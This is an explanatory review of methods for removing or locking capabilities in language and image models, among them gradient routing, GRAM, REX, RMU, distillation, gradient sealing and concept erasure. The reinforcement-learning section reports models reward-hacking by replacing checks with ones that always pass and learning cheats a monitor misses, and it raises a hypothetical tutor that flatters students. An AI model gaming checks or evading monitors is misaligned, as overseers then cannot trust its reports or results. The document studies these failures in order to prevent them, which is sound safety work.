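In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. For each token, such a model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers blocked the gradient through every number except the first in layers 6 to 18. After training, the first number was closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not blocked gradients for those words. Raising this number made the model write about California.

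Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They explain that labelled examples create features in the reserved part that are useful for a wider subject. The reserved part is active when the model reads unlabelled text on that subject, so its features help to predict that text too. This lowers the loss, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing. If the tutor's makers labelled only half of their medical passages, the reserved weights might still learn much of what the other half teaches. The reserved part would then work rather like an inoculation adapter that learns during the main training instead of before it.

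The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed words from the forest stories to them, deleted those neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little training on other stories. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labelled, the filtered model resisted retraining best. The routed model was also worse at ordinary stories, increasingly so as the researchers routed more data.

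A test on a model with 700 million parameters used much cruder labels. The researchers routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text and two virology texts. Afterwards, the loss on virology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed terms hardly changed the virology figure (0.171), so the model had become worse at predicting more than those terms.

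### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues, whose tests of how fast biology returns came up at the start, refined the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. Shilov and colleagues reserve one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer, then sort the training data into three groups:

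| Training text | What runs during prediction | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole network | Only the reserved weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The network with the reserved weights set to zero | Only the general weights |
| Everything else | The whole network | All weights |

For text on the unwanted subject, the software computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero before the update. Text in the second group trains the general weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

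In the original method, Cloud and colleagues block gradients as they pass back through the network, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Masking the gradients only after the software has computed all of them avoids this side effect. Masking every layer also leaves fewer ways for the unwanted subject to be stored in the general weights.

#### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

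Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on English children's stories and Spanish translations of them, and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much the general weights learned from it:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens alongside the English. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100% by definition.

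Leakage fell as the researchers increased the model size from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they ran a trained model on Spanish text with no masks, the reserved weights received much stronger updates, relative to their size, than from English text.

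The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English loss matched the loss a filtered model had reached about 80% of the way through training. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because many of its words never appear in English, whereas biology and medicine share most of their vocabulary.

#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A harder test used the Wikipedia model mentioned earlier. The researchers reserved weights for articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology, which make up 3.7% of the text. Other articles also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even though the researchers hadn't added errors.

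Raw losses are hard to interpret, because early in training a model can lower its loss with far less compute than it needs later. A compute ratio makes them easier to compare:

compute ratio = compute at which an ordinary model reaches the same loss / compute of the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as one trained normally on all the data, and a ratio of 0.05 means it is only as good as that normal model was after 5% of its training. Shilov and colleagues report the shortfall from 1 as a "compute penalty", which the table converts to a ratio.

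| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Filter out biology and its neighbours | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The filtered models exceed 1 on general subjects because they used the freed compute to train on more articles about those subjects. Selective Gradient Masking lost 5% on general subjects (the paper's introduction says 6%). It kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, and removed more biology than either filter. But even the simple filter removed 95% of the biology by this measure, so a developer with this exact problem might reasonably choose it. The researchers expect filtering to do worse in larger models, which may learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

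As reported earlier, restoring the masked model's biology knowledge after the deletion took about as much retraining as after filtering, and about seven times as much as after the unlearning method RMU. The masked model might have relearned slowly only because it was worse in general, so the researchers also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. The masked model took about as long to recover as the one filtered for biology alone. It recovered faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

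In principle, this method gives the tutor's makers both products from one run, because the network still contains the unwanted subject until they delete it. But with the settings above, the complete network was bad at biology too, with a ratio of only 0.15. Looser masking and more reserved neurons raised this to 0.70, and the ratio after deletion was then 0.12. A company that wants to sell the complete version would have to accept weaker removal in the version without biology.

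### One training run for several versions

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for selling or lending different versions of one model. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core network and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

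h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. A tutor for medical colleges would have m = 1 for its medical module, and one for schools would have m = 0. Roland and colleagues use the term "capability profile" for the set of capabilities a version has.

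Three settings control the training:

- p_as is the probability that a batch of text on a restricted subject also updates the core. It always updates that subject's module.
- p_cr is the probability that a randomly chosen module runs and learns during a batch of general text. The core always learns from such a batch.
- p_af sets how often text on each restricted subject appears.

In the first GRAM experiment, p_as was 0.3, so the core learned from about three in ten of the batches on restricted subjects. GRAM therefore allows some leakage in exchange for better performance on what the developer keeps.

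#### Reading the compute ratio

The first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics and a model with about 26 million parameters. Four restricted topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data, one on the general topics alone and four on the general topics plus one restricted topic each. They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

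| Compute ratio | GRAM | Separately filtered models | MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kept restricted topics | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Removed topics | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Removed topics after brief retraining | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. A ratio of 0.95 means that GRAM predicts the kept topics as well as the ordinary model did at step 9,500. The filtered models' ratio of 0.96 corresponds to step 9,600, only 100 steps later.

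The filtered models had never seen the removed topics and still scored 0.78 on them, so the 0.77 here, which corresponds to step 7,700, does not mean the removal failed. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from any story. Like the slowdowns reported for filtering, the ratio exaggerates differences in loss. With the same illustrative power of −0.1, a ratio of 0.77 would mean a loss only 2.6% higher than the ordinary model's.

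The difference is clearer in the generated stories. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

#### Four dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, computer code and general scientific papers. They gave a module each to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code such as a company's internal software. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject and 16 billion tokens of general data.

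GRAM again came close to the filtered models on general subjects, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed. It used the compute of one ordinary training run, whereas filtering needed five runs, one for each version. Turning on all four modules together did not change GRAM's performance on virology, although the researchers had never trained it with all four on. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations from one run.

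A simpler approach did nearly as well in the main comparison. The researchers trained a model on general data alone, froze it and trained one LoRA adapter for each subject. But the adapters interfered with each other, and performance fell when all four were attached. This approach also relied more on complete labels than GRAM did. In a test on a model with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid half of the labels and switched off every restricted subject. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the adapters and filtering, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

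Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each on an amount of data suited to its size. At larger sizes, models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models on that subject but stayed close on everything else. The researchers suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, while larger ones also learn the subject's own content, which a model with that subject removed can't learn from other subjects.

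The larger models also resisted retraining better, but this is partly because the researchers always retrained on about half a million tokens per subject, however large the model and its original dataset were. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion is also too high to trust, because they had changed how the software combined gradients without adjusting p_af to match.

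### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

These methods require pretraining a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge around inside a model that has already been trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The three models they tested have 128 or 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

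1. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and weaken the originals.
2. They train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. They delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

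The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The last column gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
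| REX, new experts attached | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| REX, new experts attached for fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| RMU without REX | 44.1% | 78.3% |

Adding the new experts back raises accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they contain the missing knowledge. In another of the models, deleting the same number of original experts at random had almost no effect on the score.

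REX's headline result of 42.8% applies only to a developer who fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and deletes them just before release. During fine-tuning, the router sends related text to those experts, so deleting them also removes what the model learned from it. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have these experts, so 63.0% is the better guide for their fine-tuning. That is well below RMU's 78.3%, but the model has regained more than half of what it lost, without any biology in the fine-tuning data.

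Relocating the knowledge to new experts and deleting them removed only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. The model still scored 62.9% before the RMU step. Moving knowledge that is already spread across a network seems to be much harder than controlling where it is stored during pretraining.

REX did better on cybersecurity. After the same fine-tuning with the new experts attached, the released versions of the three models scored 27.3–34.0%, compared with 51.1–59.1% for the fine-tuned originals.

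### Unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also help when a developer can detect a propensity only some of the time. Suppose the tutor is rewarded when students rate its lessons highly, and it learns to flatter them. The company could lower the reward when a monitor detects flattery, but the tutor might then learn forms of flattery that the monitor misses.

Cloud and colleagues had tried routing on a toy version of this problem, in which an agent on a five-by-five grid should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. When the trainers could identify only 5% of the squares it might reach, routing did about as well as other methods did with six times as much information.

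Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to language models. They attach two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete, and train the model with both. When a monitor flags an answer, they update only the adapter they will delete, at double strength. Otherwise, they update both. The monitor does not affect the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it. They also train the model on separate tasks with only the adapter they will keep, so that it learns to work without the other.

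In the main test, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target number and return its solution as code, along with the code that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With routing, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers during training. After the researchers deleted the adapter, the model almost never cheated in any way, and in a version of the game where cheating is impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points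 higher than the original model's. Deleting an adapter without having routed anything to it left cheating at about 22%.

This result is weaker evidence of absorption than it appears, because the model was already earning full reward with the detectable cheat. Training therefore gave it little incentive to find the other cheats and contained few examples of them to absorb. Two further experiments rule out that explanation in at least some cases. In one of six toy tasks, a small model earned extra reward for saying that a banana is "actually" or "indeed" yellow, and the monitor did not detect "indeed". Training with a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" every time. In some of the six tasks, the routed model kept producing undetectable cheats throughout training, but deleting the adapter still removed most of them.

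In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered records and 80% for one trained without routing. Without such a prompt, most of the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues point out that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

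Routing can fail here if the model comes to cheat every time, because it then produces no honest answers to learn from. It can also fail if the model stores useful skills in the adapter that the developer deletes. In the toy tasks, skipping the separate training of the retained adapter reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero in two cases.

### How cleanly capabilities separate

All of this assumes that a network can store one capability separately from the rest. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested a strict version of that assumption in *Memorization Sinks*. They trained a model on 20,000 children's stories and on another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. The repeated stories could change only a reserved set of neurons, and all other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

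The resulting model was worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary one, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage was greater the longer the model had been trained. The reserved neurons had been active throughout training, so the others had adapted to their presence. For a simplified two-layer network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deleting the reserved neuron doesn't recover the model that training without the text would have produced.

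Their alternative lets every text train the general neurons but gives each text its own fixed selection of reserved neurons. Patterns common to many texts build up in the general neurons, while details of a single text tend to survive only in the reserved neurons, which other texts rarely overwrite. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on new text, without making predictions of new text worse. This is promising for removing copied passages, but up to half of the gap remained, and the researchers did not test the method on whole subjects such as medicine.

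Roland and colleagues' tests of their settings support both criticisms of strict separation. When text on restricted topics never updated the core (p_as = 0), the compute ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did (p_as = 1), the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89. The core therefore benefits from restricted text, but training it on that text weakens removal. The parts also came to depend on each other when a module was active in every batch of general text (p_cr = 1). Switching all the modules off then reduced the ratio on general topics to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM reduce this dependence by training the general weights partly on their own.

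Removing a capability also lowers performance on neighbouring subjects, whichever method the developer uses. In the Wikipedia test, the ratio for medicine, chemistry and earth science fell to 0.62. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a general knowledge test from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing might improve the trade-off.

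Absorption could make this worse for the tutor. A passage on how kidneys filter blood might be unlabelled, but a medical module that already represents kidneys could absorb part of its content. The schools' version would then lose some biology along with the medicine. A developer could check for such losses by testing the reduced model on subjects close to the boundary, as Jin and colleagues did.

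It is also unclear how much of the results absorption explains. Ward and colleagues looked for the pattern in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had found, but did not see a strong separation between their two adapters. The fall in leakage suggests that larger models might absorb more reliably, but the researchers measured leakage only in models of up to 64 million parameters.

The largest model pretrained with routing in these studies has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The pretraining studies also measure how well a model predicts text about virology or computer security, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information that a user puts in the prompt.

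Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would survive the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a product. REX suggests that the answer may depend on when the developer deletes the removable part. In all three of its models, hazardous knowledge returned much less when the new experts stayed attached during fine-tuning than when the researchers deleted them first.

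## Erasing a capability after training and making it hard to relearn

Suppose the tutor's makers have already trained their model on complete medical textbooks and can't afford to train another. It is too late to filter the data or reserve weights for medicine, but they can still try to remove the medical knowledge by unlearning.

Researchers first used the term "unlearning" in work on privacy, where the aim is to obtain the model that training without one person's records would have produced. The aim for capabilities is looser. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep, and these need not come from the original training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) count unlearning as robust only if the capability stays weak after someone fine-tunes the model on the forget set.

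### How RMU works

RMU, the unlearning method that served as a baseline in several earlier comparisons, is short for representation misdirection for unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with the test questions on hazardous biology and computer security. RMU makes the model's activations meaningless on the forget set and keeps them as they were on the retain set. The first part of its loss is

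forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set

h_new is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how large the target activations c·u are. The squared double bars mean adding up the squared differences between h_new and c·u. If a sentence about penicillin doses produces the activations (2, 1) and c·u is (0, 6), the loss is 4 + 25 = 29. The loss reaches zero when every medical sentence produces (0, 6), so later layers get no useful information about what the sentence says.

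retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

The second part compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose activations are h_old. It grows whenever the model starts to process ordinary text differently. The full loss is

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets the balance. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The researchers used general encyclopedia text as the retain set, because text close to the forget set tended to teach the model again what it was meant to lose.

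The first version of the paper used a different direction, which ran from the model's activations when told it was an expert to its activations when told it was a novice. Pushing the activations this way lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The later version, with the random direction, also preserved general knowledge and even college biology, but it badly damaged the model's knowledge of virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed ones.

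The knowledge seemed to be gone, because simple classifiers trained on the activations could barely do better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded on the original version of a 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, the search covered only one question per subject, and the researchers suspected that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes so few layers. They did not count later fine-tuning as a threat for companies that run their own models, since these companies can apply unlearning last.

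### Why the capability comes back

Further training shows how much of a capability a model has kept after unlearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports results for gradient ascent, a simple method that reverses ordinary training to raise the model's loss on the data it should forget. This reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of retraining on 100 examples brought it back to 61.0%.

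Unlearning is another case of underspecification. Unlearning methods usually aim for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data, but many different weights produce that behaviour, and those nearest the original weights may keep most of the computations behind the old capability. Lee and colleagues tested this with an ideal version of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

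Measurements inside unlearned models fit this explanation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. The activations hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. RMU acts directly on a chosen layer, so it may produce a different pattern.

Longer unlearning makes a capability slightly harder to relearn. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the more steps the networks needed to start using the missing rules again. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

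Having once learned a more complex skill usually gives a model a large advantage in relearning it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models of up to 163 million parameters and studied how they respond to check. Some models never received any training signal on positions in check. Others learned the skill and then lost it, for example through gradient ascent or an RMU-like method. Starting from the same level of skill, the models that had never learned it needed 5–20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it.

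The models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered the skill even without examples of it. When Marosi and Antal resumed training without the moves that answer a check, these models recovered within 12 steps. They then gave 81–91% of the combined probability of legal escapes and moves that left the king in danger to the legal escapes. The same training changed that share by less than 3 percentage points in models that had never learned the skill. The advantage of having once learned the skill was smaller for grammar in a web-text model, where unlearning had reduced the skill less.

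Keeping a model from learning a skill in the first place isn't permanent protection either. In the same study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from its data. When they restored the text, the model made up half of its accuracy deficit with 2.1% as much Rust text as a normally trained model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In the chess, web-text and chemistry experiments, missing skills also became easier to learn as the model improved at everything else. The methods below try to make an unlearned model relearn a skill as slowly as a model trained on filtered data learns it, but that standard gets weaker as models improve.

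### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

A possible remedy, based on the model that started from random weights, is to train a new model from random weights by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. If the teacher is a tutor that no longer shows its medical knowledge after unlearning, the student has little medical knowledge to copy. It also doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, where that knowledge survives.

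Lee and colleagues used three unlearning methods, including RMU, to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean, and then distilled the unlearned models. The distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and distillation needed none, whereas filtering would have required a label for every document.

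The student's performance depends on how well unlearning worked on its teacher. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The teacher trained with RMU solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. With MaxEnt, the unlearning method compared with GRAM earlier, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student, though still better than its own teacher.

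Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, first mixes its weights with random noise:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it reaches at least 95% of that model's performance on the capabilities it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α destroys more of the hidden capability but makes the repair take longer.

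To measure the benefit, they compared performance on the unwanted task after retraining:

robustness = (unlearned only − UNDO) / (unlearned only − filtered)

If retraining brings the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the robustness is (80 − 35)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the computation needed to train that model. This comparison favours UNDO only if a company already has an unfiltered model, because a company starting from scratch would use less computation by filtering first.

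The evidence from a real model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and computer security knowledge, but the general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Many companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could apply unlearning before that step at little extra cost.

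### Sealing the pathways through which a model learns

A developer could try to make the network less able to learn a capability, instead of destroying what remains of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, for models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that ordinary unlearning controls a model's current outputs but may leave its gradients large, and later training depends on those gradients.

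Their method acts on gates inside the network. Each gate receives a number u and passes on u × σ(u), where σ is the usual S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The gradient that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.01 at u = −6, so a gate with a very negative input learns almost nothing. The method has three steps:

1. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject.
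2. The developer finds the gates whose inputs rose most during that training and discards the copy.
3. Starting again from the original weights, the developer trains the model to keep those inputs very negative on forbidden text.

The third step uses a seal loss:

seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²

The threshold τ is negative. If τ is −6, a gate with an input of −2 contributes 4² = 16, and one with an input of −7 contributes nothing. Two other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary performance.

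Li and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B by retraining the model on hazardous material that the method had not used. The table shows accuracy after 125 updates, or about 2,000 examples. NPO, another unlearning method, had the best competing result on computer security.

| Defence | Hazardous biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
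| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing ranked first in both subjects, but by less than a point, and RMU had the lower average on biology at three earlier checkpoints. The test was probably too mild to separate the methods. It hardly weakened RMU's effect, whereas fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions undid most of that effect in the REX experiments.

Another test measured whether models could learn facts about 20 invented authors they had never encountered. The researchers scored how easily the new facts could be extracted from each model, and took the highest score at which the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness. Sealing reduced this score from 50.1 to 27.9 for Llama-3.2-1B. The score was almost the same with and without sealing for Qwen3.5-9B (98.4 against 98.5), and higher with sealing for Llama-3.1-8B (86.2 against 53.7). The method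 evidently can't yet protect larger models reliably.

The seal is also only partial. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on text the model should handle normally. In an earlier experiment, the researchers completely blocked learning through the 10% of channels in each layer that seemed most important, but the model still learned about three-quarters as much, so it must have used other routes. Models with the seal could still learn harmless material about as well as models without it.

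### Training a model to fail outside its domain

Non-transferable learning builds the restriction into the original training objective. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted a company to be able to sell a model that works on authorised data and fails on everything else. In simplified notation, they minimise

L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 × L_A × L_dis)

L_S is the error in the intended domain and L_A is the error in the unintended one. The minus sign makes the loss fall when the model gets worse in the unintended domain. The cap of 1 stops training from making the model ever worse there at the expense of the intended domain.

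The last factor, L_dis, measures how differently the network represents the two domains internally, and is also capped. Without this factor, training might change only the final layer, which turns representations into answers, and retraining on a few examples from the unintended domain could reverse that change. Wang and colleagues thus anticipated a problem that later arose in unlearning for language models.

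The tests used networks that recognise handwritten or printed digits in images. A network trained normally on digits with coloured backgrounds also read 97.0% of plain digits correctly. With the new loss, accuracy on plain digits was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the coloured images fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

A developer may not know which unintended domains a model will be used on, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second network to generate altered versions of the intended data, at several distances and in several directions, and used these as the unintended domain. This usually worked almost as well, but one network still classified 39.2% of the digits correctly in a dataset it should have failed on. In another version, the network worked only on images that carried a faint authorising pattern, much like the password locks described earlier.

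Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. Lee and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on language models, including one with a similar form called gradient difference, which minimises the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. It has no term for internal distance, and its effect wore off quickly under retraining. The comparison doesn't show that adding such a term would help, because a classifier chooses among ten digits, while a tutor has to answer questions on subjects that share most of their words and ideas.

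### Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers also try to remove image generators' ability to depict certain subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives the example of making a model less able to turn photographs into realistic nude images. It lists methods whose effects survive later fine-tuning as a research priority.

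Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. The network predicts the noise in the current image x, either with a text prompt c, written ε(x, c), or without one, written ε(x). The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's influence on the picture. In a method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, the developer reverses this influence for one concept. To erase zebras, they fine-tune a copy of the model so that its prediction for "zebra" matches

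ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where both predictions come from the original model and η sets the strength. The word "zebra" now steers the picture away from zebras. The developer needs no photographs of zebras, because the original model supplies the target. Other methods edit the layers that connect words to the picture, so that "zebra" has the same effect as "horse" or as an empty prompt.

Erasure tends to spread to related concepts, because the network uses many of the same features to draw, for example, zebras and horses. A developer can counter this by also training the copy to keep its old predictions for horses, but has to think of each related concept that needs protection. Erasure can also be superficial, as it can in language models. Minh Pham and colleagues showed in 2023 that models edited with several erasure methods could still produce the erased concepts without any further change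 to their weights.

Even if the edit removed everything specific to zebras, the model would still retain the concepts of horses, stripes, black and white. Shaswati Saha and colleagues found in 2025 that describing an erased object by its kind and attributes could bring it back, and that erasure could make attributes appear on the wrong objects.

Diffusion models can combine parts in this way even if the whole was missing from their training data. In 2023 Maya Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of simple shapes and left out certain combinations of shape, colour and size. With enough training, the models could draw the missing combinations. A developer who wants to prevent recomposition might therefore have to remove one of the parts as well, but removing stripes to prevent zebras would also make the model worse at drawing other striped things.

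### How much hostile training the defences withstand

Casper and Mindermann report, based on tests by people other than the methods' developers, that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

The newer claims don't overturn this. Li and colleagues retrained their models on hazardous material for only 150 updates, which is too few to challenge a limit of several hundred. *Where, What, and How to Forget* introduces LOCUS, a method that slows relearning by choosing where in the network to intervene. After 100 steps of retraining, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% on hazardous biology with LOCUS and 64.5% with gradient ascent, compared with 64.8% for the original model. LOCUS therefore delayed the recovery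 but didn't prevent most of it.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from adjusting a grid of weights as a whole, rather than adjusting each entry separately as common training software does. With every unlearning objective tested, including RMU, this made the removed text harder to extract after retraining. With one objective, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the text. However, the retraining used only a tenth of the forget set, so the result is weak evidence of what someone with plenty of relevant data could recover.

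Of these methods, distillation has the strongest case for exceeding the limit. After Lee and colleagues retrained their small models for 500 steps, those distilled from a good teacher still resembled filtered ones. The erasure would also be expected to last longer because distillation discards most or all of the old weights. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the results on Gemma were weaker.

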